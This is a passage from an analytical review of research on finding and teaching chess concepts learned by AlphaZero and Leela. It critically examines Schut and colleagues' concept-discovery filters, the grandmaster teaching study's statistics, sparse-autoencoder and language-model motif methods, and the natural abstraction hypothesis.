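4. Find the sparsest vector that scores the preferred line at least as high as the rejected ones at every step.

As in a linear probe, the vector's score for a position is the weighted sum v · z. In symbols, the fourth step is to

minimise ‖v‖₁

subject to v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t, j) for every t up to T and every j up to T̃.

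Here z⁺(t) contains the layer's activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻(t, j) contains the activations after t moves of the rejected line that starts at step j. T is the length of the preferred line, and T̃ is the latest step at which a rejected line starts. As in McGrath and colleagues' probes, ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values.

As stated, this problem has a useless solution, because a vector of zeros satisfies every condition and no vector is sparser. A real calculation needs another requirement, such as a minimum gap between the two scores. The following example uses a minimum gap of 1.

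Suppose a layer has only two activations. After the first move, they are (3, 4) in the preferred line and (1, 1) in the rejected one, a difference of (2, 3). After the second move, they are (4, 1) and (2, 2), a difference of (2, −1). The weights v₁ and v₂ must therefore satisfy

2v₁ + 3v₂ ≥ 1 and 2v₁ − v₂ ≥ 1.

If only the first move counted, the smallest solution would be v = (0, ⅓), because the second activation differs more between the lines. But after the second move, this vector gives the preferred line a lower score than the rejected one. The smallest vector that meets both conditions is (½, 0), which gives the second activation no weight. The first activation is higher in the preferred line after each move, so it is a better candidate for the reason behind the whole plan.

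Schut and colleagues call a concept dynamic if it shows up over a sequence of positions, and they distinguish two kinds of plan. In active planning, the preferred line increases the concept, for example by making the pieces more active. In prophylactic planning, the preferred line avoids something, such as losing a piece, so they reverse the inequality. The calculation alone does not distinguish the two, because changing the sign of every weight turns a solution of one problem into a solution of the other.

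Finding a vector that meets the conditions is not evidence of a concept. Schut and colleagues set T̃ to T − 5, so if rejected lines can start at three different points, the preferred line is eight moves long and there are at most 24 conditions. The vector has one weight per activation, and layer 19, one of the two layers they searched, has 16,384 activations. With so many more weights than conditions, some vector will nearly always fit, even if AlphaZero chose its line for reasons that apply to no other position. Requiring several rejected lines and a sparse vector narrows the choice but doesn't remove this problem. Schut and colleagues expect many of their candidates to be familiar concepts or to apply to only one position.

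### Validation on known concepts

Before using the method to look for unknown concepts, Schut and colleagues checked that it could recover known ones. They knew which positions contained each known concept, so they could write the conditions directly from labelled examples. According to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess website Lichess, the known concepts included the presence of particular pieces, Stockfish concepts such as space and open files, openings, and themes from the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of positions for testing chess programs. Schut and colleagues report that the method found good vectors for known concepts from little data.

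In the preprint, they also amplified the vectors of known concepts in the network's activations to test whether these vectors influence its output as well as separating labelled positions.

These checks support the assumption that a sparse linear vector can capture a chess concept in AlphaZero, but they are less informative about the search for new concepts. A vector for a known concept comes from many positions that share a label, while a candidate for a new concept comes from one position and its search tree. There is also no independent way to check what the candidate vector stands for. The article therefore relies on two filters.

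### Teaching a student network

The first filter, teachability, applies the transfer test from Schut and colleagues' definition of a concept. A vector that captures only the peculiarities of a single position should fail this test.

Schut and colleagues first collect prototypes, which are other positions where the same vector satisfies the same kind of conditions. They run a search on each position in a large set and keep those where AlphaZero's preferred line scores at least as high on the vector as an inferior line at every step. A meaningless vector would also have prototypes, so they are used in the test but are not themselves evidence that the vector means something. If each of eight comparisons were a coin toss, such a vector would pass all eight in one position out of 256, and the real rate would be higher because successive positions in a line are similar.

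The student is an earlier version of AlphaZero. It has to understand chess but not the concept, so Schut and colleagues measure how often it agrees with the finished network, the teacher, on the best move in the concept's prototypes:

overlap = (number of positions where both networks rank the same move first) / (number of positions).

They choose the latest version whose overlap is below 0.2. They then split the prototypes at random into a training set and a test set, and train the student to match the teacher's move probabilities on the training set. The quantity that training lowers is

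Σ KL(π_t(x), π_s(x)),

where the sum runs over the training prototypes x, π_t and π_s are the teacher's and student's move probabilities, and KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Finally, they measure the overlap on the test set. If a student agreed with the teacher on 6 of 40 test positions before training and on 20 afterwards, its overlap would have risen from 0.15 to 0.5. It could not have achieved this by memorising answers, since it never trained on those 40 positions.

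Students might improve from any lessons by a much stronger player, so Schut and colleagues trained control students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Students trained on a concept's prototypes did better on that concept than the controls. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they reached a level that took AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations of self-play. Part of this speed must come from having a teacher, because the student is given good moves that self-play has to discover.

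The results are harder to interpret because the students that trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions than the students that trained on random positions did. So the prototypes seem to be better teaching material in general, perhaps because they come with clearer plans. The students still learned the concept's own positions faster than random ones, as we would expect if the prototypes had something specific in common. But comparing the prototypes with those of a different discovered concept would test this better than comparing them with random positions.

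The fact that a concept can be taught to a student is also weak evidence that it is new to humans. The article's training curves come from a student saved after 16,000 training iterations. In the run that Kramnik assessed, AlphaZero had only a crude understanding of material at about that stage, so a concept could easily be new to such a student even if any club player would know it.

This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. According to the article, this is because the rule for choosing the student requires a version with an overlap below 0.2. The figure therefore does not mean that students tried and failed to learn all of those concepts.

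### Comparing AlphaZero's games with human games

The second filter is novelty. To avoid relying on anyone's opinion of what is new, Schut and colleagues compare positions from AlphaZero's games with positions from grandmasters' games. They run AlphaZero's network on both sets and collect the activations at each layer into two tables, one for each set, with a row for each position.

They first compare the tables' ranks. A table's rank is the number of independent directions in its rows. For example, the rows (1, 0, 2), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 3) have rank 2, because the third is the sum of the first two. Each table has 17,184 positions, which is more than the number of activations in any layer, so the number of positions does not limit the rank.

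| | Input | Layer 19 | Layer 20 | Layer 21 | Layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters' games | 730 | 7,857 | 64 | 86 | 6,544 |
| AlphaZero's games | 728 | 8,269 | 64 | 88 | 6,771 |
| Highest possible rank | 7,616 | 16,384 | 64 | 256 | 16,384 |

The rank is about 5% higher for AlphaZero's games at layer 19, the last layer in the main body of the network, and about 3% higher at layer 23, in the part that chooses moves. Schut and colleagues take this as a sign that AlphaZero's games contain concepts that human games lack, and they looked for new concepts in these two layers.

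They then give each candidate its own novelty score. For each table, they use a singular value decomposition to find a series of directions at right angles to one another, in order of how much of the activations each accounts for. They rebuild the concept vector as closely as possible from the first k directions of each series. The score is

E_human(k) − E_AZ(k),

where E is the error that remains. Suppose the vector is (0.6, 0.8), the first human direction is (1, 0) and the first AlphaZero direction is (0, 1). With k = 1, the human direction can reproduce the 0.6 but misses the 0.8, while the AlphaZero direction reproduces the 0.8 and misses the 0.6. If we measure the error by the length of what is missing, the score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A concept passes if its score is positive for every k that the researchers tried. (The article's formula takes the directions from a matrix whose columns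 have one entry per position. A concept vector has one entry per activation, so the directions must in fact come from the decomposition's other matrix.)

The novelty filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first one. Out of 10,000 candidates, these percentages would leave about 175.

### What the ranks can show

Schut and colleagues informally call rank a proxy for the number of concepts, but it is a loose one. A concept such as mobility may span many directions, and several concepts can share a few directions if their representations overlap. The extra 412 directions at layer 19 could correspond to 412 concepts, a handful, or none.

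A higher rank also does not show that AlphaZero's games contain everything in human games and more. The two ranks at layer 19 add up to 16,126, less than the 16,384 dimensions, so the two sets of directions could have none in common. The ranks are also consistent with all the human directions lying within AlphaZero's. Human games probably produce some directions that AlphaZero's games do not. To measure the overlap, researchers would have to compare the directions themselves, as the novelty score does for one vector at a time.

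Differences between the games could also affect the ranks. AlphaZero's games are longer than human ones, for example, and may therefore contain more varied positions. Schut and colleagues answer that the raw input has a slightly lower rank for AlphaZero's games, so more varied input cannot explain the higher ranks inside the network. This check is reasonable but incomplete. The input rank depends on which pieces stand on which squares, and two sets of games can place the same pieces on the same squares but in very different combinations. A network mostly encodes such combinations, such as a rook attacking a queen.

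### The network's home ground

Both comparisons represent the games using AlphaZero's own network, which was trained on positions from AlphaZero's games. Its activations may vary more on positions like those than on positions rarely seen in training, whatever ideas the players had. If so, the higher rank would reflect the network's familiarity with the positions.

The novelty score may have a similar bias. The candidate vectors come from positions in AlphaZero's games, so directions that summarise those games are already better suited to reconstructing the vectors. An ordinary concept might score as novel if the researchers had fitted its vector to AlphaZero's positions. The test also requires only a positive score at every k, however small, and nearly three quarters of the teachable concepts passed.

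Two controls could settle much of this. Researchers could run both sets of games through a network trained on human games, such as Maia. If AlphaZero's games still had the higher rank, familiarity could not be the reason. They could also fit vectors for well-known concepts, such as forks and space, to positions from AlphaZero's games and calculate the vectors' novelty scores. If most of them passed the filter, it would not be detecting novelty.

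The score can also err in the opposite direction. It treats whatever AlphaZero's network computes on grandmasters' positions as human, but the network may detect an idea that neither player noticed. Suppose a grandmaster overlooks a quiet queen retreat that wins. If the network encodes why the retreat wins, that information contributes to the "human" directions. The filter could therefore reject a concept that no human has, because positions that call for it occur in human games.

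### New concept or new weighting

Even a candidate that passes perfect filters might not be a new concept. Suppose a layer has three activations, which encode material, king safety and space, and AlphaZero differs from human players only in giving material less weight and space more. In some position, human players choose a line that wins a pawn, while AlphaZero chooses one that gains a unit of space. The difference between AlphaZero's line and the rejected one is (−1, 0, 1), so the method will return a vector that gives space a positive weight, material a negative weight, or both. The method will treat this vector as a concept, even though AlphaZero is only weighing ideas that people already have differently.

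This vector could pass both filters. A student that overvalues material would improve after seeing examples, and AlphaZero's games would contain more positions of this type than human games do. So we can't tell from the method's success in finding teachable vectors whether AlphaZero has new concepts or weighs old ones differently.

The examples in the article look more like the second case. In one, the natural move is to develop the bishop to e3, but AlphaZero first plays it to g5, provoking Black to attack it by moving a pawn to h6, and only then retreats to e3. Both ideas, developing a piece and provoking a weakness, are familiar. But several moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, nine points for six by the standard piece values. Schut and colleagues explain that after this sacrifice White stands better if Black's pawn is on h6, where it leaves the king exposed,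 but has a lost position if the pawn is still on h7.

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* uses the same position to argue that strong players often know the concept and spot it, but miss a critical move later in the line. On this view, a grandmaster who plays the bishop straight to e3 falls short in calculation, and AlphaZero's advantage comes from its search. The method doesn't rule this out, because it takes both the preferred and the rejected lines from the search tree. But the student networks provide partial evidence against it. The researchers compared the students' first choices with the teacher's using the networks alone, so whatever the students learned did not depend on searching through future moves.

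In a second example of the same concept, AlphaZero advances a pawn in front of its own king and sacrifices it to open the position. This plan also goes against the usual priority of material and king safety. Schut and colleagues say both positions involve tactics that exploit the opponent's weaknesses for strategic ends, often by improving the placement of the player's own pieces. They concede that it isn't clear what exactly the examples have in common or what makes them one distinct concept for AlphaZero. The vector might represent several ideas that happen to fit the same conditions.

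To find out how discovered concepts relate to human ones, they fitted a graph whose links run between discovered concepts, Stockfish's concepts and those from the Strategic Test Suite. The weight of a link depends on how strongly two concepts are related and how often they occur together. The concept behind the two examples has

- a positive link to White's space, which fits plans that gain space,
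- a negative link from White's space, perhaps because it is easier to gain space when one has little, and
- positive links to and from recapture, perhaps because the plan often wins back material later.

In the preprint, Schut and colleagues also report links to king safety and to rooks. All these links make sense, but sensible links are easy to find afterwards. The graph contains 29% of all possible links, so any discovered concept will probably have several that someone can explain. A link to space also doesn't show that the discovered concept is built from the concept of space, because two different concepts may occur in the same positions.

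A sharper test would be to rebuild each discovered vector from the vectors of known concepts, just as the novelty score is computed by rebuilding it from directions in the games. If space, recapture, material and king safety together reproduced most of the vector, AlphaZero would be weighting known concepts in a new way. A large remainder would be evidence of something else, though it could still be a human concept missing from the list.

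Schut and colleagues themselves suggest that AlphaZero differs from people largely in its priors, meaning its expectations about which concepts matter in which positions. It puts less emphasis on material and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. They also note that people have other aims when they play. A human player may choose a line because the opponent is tired or short of time, while AlphaZero is trained to find the best move. Some differences between human and AlphaZero moves may therefore have nothing to do with which concepts each uses or how much weight each gives them.

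A new combination of familiar ideas can be a new concept, since many human concepts are combinations too. A gambit, for example, gives up a pawn for faster development, and someone who understands both parts can still learn when the exchange is worth making by studying gambits. Schut and colleagues similarly argue that an idea can be new because of the particular arrangements of pieces in which it applies, even if it belongs to a familiar category such as sacrificing material. Such an idea fits their definition of a concept as a useful unit of knowledge. All four grandmasters who studied such positions then solved a larger share of new ones, so the examples seem to contain something useful even to experts. But the evidence that AlphaZero has a "machine-unique concept" is weak if the term means a feature of chess that people have never noticed in any form.

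### Contrasting lines with a sparse dictionary

Schut and colleagues solve a separate problem for each candidate concept. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) applies the same contrast between good and bad lines of play to Leela Chess Zero, but fits a single sparse dictionary to many lines at once.

The dictionary receives two sets of activations together, one from the starting position and one from a position later in a line. For each starting position, Poupart makes one such pair with a good line and another with a bad line. The features fall into two groups. Common features, c, should describe the starting position and so be equally active for both lines. Differentiating features, d, should describe what is special about each line. Fitting the dictionary therefore lowers, besides the usual reconstruction error and sparsity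 penalty, the quantity

‖c⁺ − c⁻‖₁ + ‖d⁺ ⊙ d⁻‖₁,

where + marks the good line, − marks the bad line, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The first term penalises common features that differ between the lines. The second penalises differentiating features that are active in both. If such a feature has an activation of 3 in the good line and 0 in the bad one, it adds nothing to the penalty, but with activations of 3 and 2 it adds 6.

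If this worked well, a linear probe should distinguish good lines from bad ones much better with the differentiating features than with the common ones. Poupart measured this with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The probe scored 0.566 with the differentiating features, 0.537 with the common ones and 0.578 with both. Random guessing would score 0.5 if good and bad lines are equally frequent, so neither group helps much in identifying the better line. Poupart writes that the common features did better, but the paper's table shows the opposite.

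The features had other faults. Poupart found 153 common features that were hardly ever active and 119 differentiating features that were active more than 10% of the time, which is a lot for features meant to pick out special plans. Some common features seemed to have memorised particular lines. Poupart claims to have discovered new strategic concepts, but the two features described in detail, which were hand-picked, seem to concern the protection of pieces and threats by a rook, and chess players have names for both. Poupart also had no counterpart to the novelty filter, so the study gives a possible method for finding machine-unique concepts but no good example of such a concept.

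Dictionaries may still be the right tool despite poor separation in one study. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) argues that sparse autoencoders are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to working with known ones, and that this explains their mixed record. On 113 tasks where researchers had chosen the concept in advance, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, a classifier that read a dictionary's features did no better than one that read the language model's activations directly. This is unsurprising, because a dictionary only approximates the activations and loses some information. When researchers don't know what to look for, though, a dictionary gives them a list of candidate concepts, which a probe can't do. In one study that *Position* describes, a dictionary helped researchers find concepts in news headlines that predict how many readers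 engage with them.

Peng and colleagues, however, call a concept "unknown" if the researcher couldn't have named it in advance, even if the concept itself is familiar. For example, a researcher may know what surprise is without knowing that it makes people click on headlines. A dictionary could therefore succeed by this standard while returning only concepts from the overlap between the two sets.

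Their procedure also depends on describing each feature in words. In many of the studies they cite, a language model reads the texts on which a feature is most active and proposes what they have in common. Researchers can then label new texts by this description and check whether the concept predicts the outcome, without using the dictionary again. This check is useful for concepts that people can describe, but a machine-unique concept might fail at the naming step and be grouped with meaningless features as uninterpretable. Teaching by example avoids this difficulty. Researchers could train a student network on positions where an unnamed feature is active in good lines, and keep the feature if the student then plays better in new positions of the same kind.

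## Teaching machine concepts to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues also taught four human grandmasters by example. All four were in the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players, and the preprint names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each has held a world championship title, though Hou's was the women's title and Vachier-Lagrave's was in blitz. Kramnik had studied AlphaZero's games for McGrath and colleagues, so he already knew something about how it plays.

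### The procedure and the scores

Each player worked on three or four concepts. In the first phase, they had two hours to solve four puzzles on each concept. In the second, they spent an hour studying the same puzzles with the lines AlphaZero's search preferred. In the third, they had two hours to solve new puzzles on the same concepts. A player with three concepts therefore had about ten minutes to solve each puzzle and five to study each solution. The players worked at home, so the study relied on them not to consult an engine. Their low scores in the first phase suggest that they didn't.

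An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, although according to the preprint, the right move for the wrong reason counted as incorrect. This rule reduces the problem of lucky guesses, but it requires someone to interpret the player's reasons, ideally without knowing which phase the answer came from.

The researchers randomly split the puzzles between the first and third phases. They never told the players which puzzles shared a concept or what the concepts were. They gave each player different concepts, 13 in all, because they couldn't tell beforehand which ones people could learn. The drawback is that no concept was tested on more than one player.

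The preprint reports the scores as percentages and the journal article as counts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study | Percentages in the preprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 0% to 42% |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 33% to 58% |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 25% to 42% |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 38% to 44% |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | |

The two versions agree except on the last player's second score. The article gives 7 out of 15, which is 47%, but the preprint gives 44% and the article lists the improvement as 6 percentage points. Both figures fit 7 out of 16, so the 15 may be a misprint.

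### What the numbers can support

The players found AlphaZero's move in 25% of puzzles before studying and 47% afterwards. A simple way to test this difference is to suppose that studying had no effect and that all 103 answers were independent. The overall share of correct answers is 37/103, or 0.359, and the difference in standard errors is

z = (0.471 − 0.250) / √(0.359 × 0.641 × (1/52 + 1/51)) ≈ 2.3.

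Under these assumptions, a difference at least this large in either direction would arise by chance about 2% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is about 4 to 40 percentage points.

But the answers are not independent. A player who grasps an idea will tend to solve several of the test puzzles that depend on it, and a tired player will tend to miss several. So 103 answers from four people contain less information than 103 answers from different people. A paired t-test on the four players' gains, which treats each player as one observation, gives a p-value of 0.045 if the last player scored 7 out of 15 and 0.058 if the score was 7 out of 16. Whether the result meets the conventional 5% threshold therefore depends on what may be a misprint. One player accounts for five of the 11 additional correct answers, and without that player the simple test gives a p-value of about 0.14.

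Schut and colleagues instead analyse the results by concept and report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. This standard error looks too small. The players improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two, and the changes add up to 11. The least spread-out whole-number changes that fit these totals are five gains of two puzzles, three gains of one, three zeros and two losses of one. Even these have a standard error of 0.32, so the average gain is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. This is still some evidence of improvement, but much less than the article implies.

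In the abstract, the researchers call the study preliminary and small in scale and present the result as a proof of concept.

### From a bishop move to a queen sacrifice

In one puzzle, a player had to learn to delay developing the bishop to e3. The grandmaster played it there at once, whereas AlphaZero made a move to g5 first.

1. Black attacks the bishop by advancing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3.
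2. Black castles. White's knight captures on d4, a black pawn recaptures, and White's queen takes that pawn.
3. Black's knight jumps to g4, which opens a line from Black's bishop to the white queen.
4. White leaves the queen where it is and takes the knight with the h-pawn. Black's bishop captures the queen, and White's bishop recaptures.

This queen sacrifice works only because Black's pawn is on h6. White lures it there with a bishop detour that loses no time, since the bishop takes one extra move to reach e3 and Black uses one to push the pawn. If White plays the bishop straight to e3 and both sides otherwise make the same moves, the resulting position differs only in that Black's pawn is still on h7, which makes the comparison cleaner than is usually possible in chess.

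A player could take a narrow lesson from this, such as provoking the h-pawn before settling the bishop. That lesson would not help with another puzzle on the same concept, in which AlphaZero moves its queen to d2. The grandmaster who commented on the move called it useful because it stops a black knight from reaching e4 and protects the pawn on f4. The real point comes five moves later, when White sacrifices the b-pawn in front of its king. White then sacrifices a knight on d5, and the line ends with a bishop capture on a6 and an advantage for White.

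Schut and colleagues describe both solutions as quiet moves that improve a piece's position and prepare an unconventional long-term sacrifice. The description fits the two puzzles, but it would also fit many human games, and a player couldn't use it to decide when to look for such a move. AlphaZero may have a more specific concept that the description doesn't capture.

The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four others afterwards. This result alone is weak evidence of learning. If the player would have solved two of the eight puzzles anyway, the random split would put both in the later set in 6 of 28 cases, or about 21% of the time.

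### Concepts that the players did not learn

In the preprint, Schut and colleagues also examine a concept that a player did not learn. They mention several factors that may have affected scores, including the difficulty of individual puzzles, how teachable a concept is, and overthinking. They conclude from the eight improvements that people could learn most of the concepts.

With four puzzles before studying and four after, however, we cannot tell from the scores which concepts were learnable. Suppose that all 13 were equally learnable, and that studying any of them raised a player's chance of solving a puzzle from 25% to 47%. Some scores would still stay level or fall by chance. On average, scores would rise for about eight concepts, stay level for three and fall for two, which is what happened. If studying had no effect, between four and five scores would rise on average, and as many would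 fall.

The five concepts without an improvement therefore need no special explanation. It is equally possible that the players learned a few concepts well and others not at all. Researchers would need to test each concept on several players or with many more puzzles to tell which is the case.

### What the players said

The players praised the puzzles and the solutions. Their comments include "clever", "very interesting" and "something new", and one player called an idea very nice but hard to spot. They also found the positions very complicated, with no obvious plan.

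These comments are good evidence that AlphaZero's lines surprised some of the best players in the world, but weaker evidence of new concepts. A move can surprise players because they have never met the idea behind it, or because they know the idea but did not expect it to work in that position. None of the published comments names a feature shared by the puzzles on one concept. This is unsurprising, since the players did not know how the puzzles were grouped, but it means the comments cannot confirm that the groups make sense to a human expert.

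### A concept, a habit or a sense of AlphaZero's taste

The scores could have risen without anyone learning the concepts. A player might have acquired

- the concept, and so be able to tell when a position calls for it,
- a habit of considering moves that players usually dismiss, such as quiet retreats and long-term sacrifices, or
- a sense of AlphaZero's taste, which would help the player guess its move without seeing why it is best.

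The players gave the wrong answer in 39 of the 52 original puzzles and then saw AlphaZero's solutions, so they could easily have picked up a habit of assuming that the natural move was wrong. A general lesson like this is also more likely because the positions weren't labeled by concept. A player had to pick out three or four hidden groups from 12 or 16 positions before learning what any group had in common.

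Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may have been primed to look for counterintuitive moves, but reply that top players routinely look for non-obvious ideas and so should be harder to prime than weaker players. This is plausible for tournament games, but puzzle solvers can also consider what kind of answer the setter is likely to want. The rule about wrong reasoning offers some protection against guesses based on the kind of move AlphaZero tends to play, but not against a habit of looking at unusual moves, because a player who finds a move that way may then calculate correctly why it works.

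Each possibility predicts different results on positions that the study did not include.

| What the player acquired | AlphaZero puzzles on concepts the player has not studied | Positions where the natural move is best | Positions with several equally good moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept | No change | No change | No change |
| A habit | More correct answers | No change, or more mistakes | More unusual moves |
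| A sense of AlphaZero's taste | More correct answers | No change, or more mistakes | AlphaZero's choice more often |

The study would have benefited most from a control group of players who studied unrelated AlphaZero positions, like the random positions Schut and colleagues used with the student networks. The researchers could also have tested each player on the concepts taught to another player. If players had improved just as much on those, their improvement would not have been specific to the concepts they studied.

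The researchers treated AlphaZero's choice as the only correct move, but in many positions a second move may be just as strong. A player who switches from that move to AlphaZero's gains a point without playing any better. An independent engine could identify these cases. Players could also continue the position against AlphaZero, which is similar to something Schut and colleagues suggest for the study phase. In the puzzle with the bishop on g5, a player who understands the idea should be willing to give up the queen when Black's pawn is on h6 but not when it is on h7.

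Other researchers can do much of this work without access to AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues cannot share the program or its games, and they keep the players' individual answers private, but they have published all the puzzles. A new study could give these puzzles to weaker players, who are far more numerous, although Schut and colleagues suspect that only players already at the frontier of human knowledge can learn what lies beyond it.

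### Changes in professional play

Professionals had been learning from AlphaZero in a less controlled way before this study. Press and Golubev describe one idea highlighted in *Game Changer*, the march of the rook's pawn. When the opponent has castled kingside, AlphaZero often advances its h-pawn as far as h6, where it restricts the king's movement. In *AlphaZero Ideas* (2022), which Schut and colleagues cite as preliminary work, González-Díaz and Palacios-Huerta asked whether human players have adopted such ideas.

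Researchers can easily track an idea like the pawn march by counting how often it occurs in grandmasters' games each year, but it is much harder to establish why the number changes. Professionals prepare with several engines, so a player may have got the idea from Leela or Stockfish. A player may also have memorised the march as part of one opening.

Players would give better evidence of having learned a concept if they advanced the pawn in unfamiliar positions where the advance is strong, but not in similar positions where it is weak. Professional games could provide such evidence on a far larger scale than a study of four people. But nobody assigns professionals at random to learn from AlphaZero, so a comparison over time would have to separate AlphaZero's influence from other changes in chess.

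### Putting engine ideas into words

Schut and colleagues taught by example partly to avoid having to describe the concepts. But a player could check a description against new positions, notice when it fails and pass it on to somebody else.

Press and Golubev test how well language models describe the difference between a strong move and a weaker one. They take 100 positions from master games and use Stockfish to generate continuations of both moves in each. The positions that follow the strong move form a good group, and those that follow the weaker move form a worse one. The language model sees four positions from each group and has to propose a motif, written as a short program, that is true of the good positions and false of the others.

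They then apply the motif to eight new good positions, eight new bad ones and eight "nearby negatives", in which play began with the strong move but the player later threw the advantage away. The nearby negatives help rule out motifs that distinguish the good positions from the bad ones only by accident. In one example, the motif was that Black has a pawn on d6. This was true of the good positions and false of the bad ones, but it was also true of a nearby negative, so it could not explain the advantage. The motif's score is its lowest accuracy across the three groups. If it is right about all the good positions, seven of the eight bad ones and two of the eight nearby negatives, it scores 25%.

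When Press and Golubev asked eight language models directly for motifs, the average scores ranged from 3.1% to 17.3%. Many motifs just listed where certain pieces stood. Their method, BinProp, first has the model build a collection of general motifs by proposing them one at a time. A program checks each motif on 100,000 winning and 100,000 losing positions. Being ahead in material, for instance, holds in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones. BinProp keeps a motif if the gap between the two percentages exceeds one percentage point and the motif does not overlap too much with a better one already in the collection. It then selects the motifs that best fit the move in question. With BinProp, the average scores rose to between 17.4% and 29.6%.

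These scores are hard to interpret without a chance level to compare them with. Tossing a coin for every position would score about 35% on average, while tossing it once per group and giving that answer for all eight positions would score 12.5%. The positions in a group resemble one another, so a real motif tends to be right or wrong about most of them together, and the relevant chance level lies somewhere between these figures. BinProp is clearly better than simply asking, but a typical motif still fails on at least one group.

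The low averages may reflect difficulty in choosing motifs more than in finding them. When Press and Golubev used the correct answers to pick the best of the motifs that the eight models had selected for each position, the average score was 66%. This suggests that many positions had a good description among the candidates, although picking the best match after seeing the answers also lets chance matches raise the score.

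Most of the motifs are familiar ideas, such as a material advantage or having both bishops, but some are not. One of the unfamiliar motifs is true if the share of legal moves that risk losing the moved piece is at least 12 percentage points higher for the opponent. Players have no name for this, but they would recognise it as something like a lack of safe moves. It is a small example of a useful feature that people can understand once a program has defined it. However, it came from a language model and Stockfish's evaluations, not from the activations of a self-play network.

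Fifteen titled players compared explanations from BinProp with those from direct prompting. They preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 responses, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, so the preference may be due to chance. When two players judged the same question, they agreed only 63% of the time. The players judged only which explanation was better, and nobody tested whether they found better moves after reading it, which is what Schut and colleagues measured. Press and Golubev cite related work by Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) that comes closer to such a test. It turns engine lines into written plans and tests whether people and language models can use the plans when the opponent replies differently.

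Press and Golubev also compared BinProp with an earlier method that does read a self-play network. It uses 21 probes for human concepts in Leela Chess Zero and has a language model write a commentary based on the five most relevant. With the best of the eight models, this method scored 5.1%, compared with 29.6% for BinProp. The comparison gives BinProp an advantage, because the earlier method's commentary had to be translated into programs before it could be scored. A commentary built from 21 human concepts could also describe a machine-unique concept only as a combination of those 21.

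### New words for machine concepts

People could invent new words for concepts that existing words cannot describe. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose this for AI systems in general in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They assume that humans and machines have different concepts, and they treat understanding a machine as a communication problem. New words would let people refer to the machine's concepts and teach it human ones. A good new word, in their view, is general enough to apply in many contexts but specific enough to convey precise information. Kim also co-wrote the grandmaster study, which likewise suggests that a truly novel concept may need a new term.

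As a demonstration, Hewitt and colleagues gave language models a new word that controls the length of a response and another that makes responses more varied. People already understand length and variety, so these words convey human concepts to the machine. A word for teaching a person a machine's concept would have to convey that concept from the machine to the person, who would need some other way to learn what the word means.

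Chess players learn words such as "gambit" partly by seeing many examples, and few of them could give an exact definition. Researchers could likewise invent a name for the concept behind the bishop move to g5 and the queen move to d2 and convey its meaning through examples, even though Schut and colleagues cannot say exactly what the two positions have in common.

The published puzzles could be used to test whether such names help. One group of players would study AlphaZero's solutions without labels, as the grandmasters did. A second group would study them with an invented name for each concept, and a third with those names assigned to puzzles at random. If the second group scored better on new puzzles than the third, the puzzles for each concept would have something in common that people can learn. The players could then sort unlabelled positions by name. If they agreed with one another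 and with AlphaZero's concept vectors, the names would have a shared meaning, even if nobody could define them yet.

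## Whether capable learners converge on the same concepts

People could learn AlphaZero's concepts more easily if getting strong at chess led every player towards the same ideas. The natural abstraction hypothesis is a general claim of this kind. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, John Wentworth (2021) proposes that most physical systems have short summaries containing all the information about them that is relevant elsewhere. He expects very different learners to arrive at roughly the same summaries, which he identifies with the concepts people use. For example, a gear consists of a huge number of moving atoms, but a learner needs only the gear's angle to predict how the rest of the gearbox will move.

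### Three claims in one hypothesis

Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims and suggests an experiment for each.

- Abstractability: most physical systems have short summaries of this kind. To test this, researchers could simulate a system in detail and measure how much information about one part is relevant far away from it.
- Human-compatibility: people use these summaries in everyday thought and language. Researchers could check whether the summaries from the simulation match concepts that people recognise.
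- Convergence: a wide variety of learners use approximately the same summaries. Researchers could train systems in a simulated environment whose abstractions they know, and look for those abstractions inside the systems.

The AlphaZero experiments come close to testing whether capable learners converge on the natural summaries of chess, but nobody has worked out independently which summaries are natural, so the experiments use human concepts instead. They therefore test two claims together, that capable learners converge on the same concepts and that those concepts match human ones. If the experiments had not found human concepts in AlphaZero, we would not know which claim was wrong.

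Wentworth expects short summaries mainly because noise and chaos destroy detail. If balls bounce around in a box for long enough, their exact starting positions become useless for prediction, and only quantities such as their total energy still matter. The rules of chess and Go add no noise of this kind, and a single stone on the far side of a Go board can decide a ladder. The hypothesis may still hold for games for a different reason, since a player with limited time and memory has to ignore most details.

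In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) break the natural abstraction hypothesis into nine smaller claims and mention AlphaZero's human chess concepts as evidence for it. One claim is that natural abstractions are roughly discrete. A gear has a rotation speed and a temperature, but also infinitely many mixtures of them, such as twice the speed plus three times the temperature. If learners could settle on any mixture, two learners might track the same information without sharing any concepts.

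The chess evidence that concepts are discrete is weak. Stockfish's threats score first became easier to predict from AlphaZero's activations and later became harder. We would expect this if both programs track the same threats but weight them differently, and nothing in the results suggests that one weighting is the natural one.

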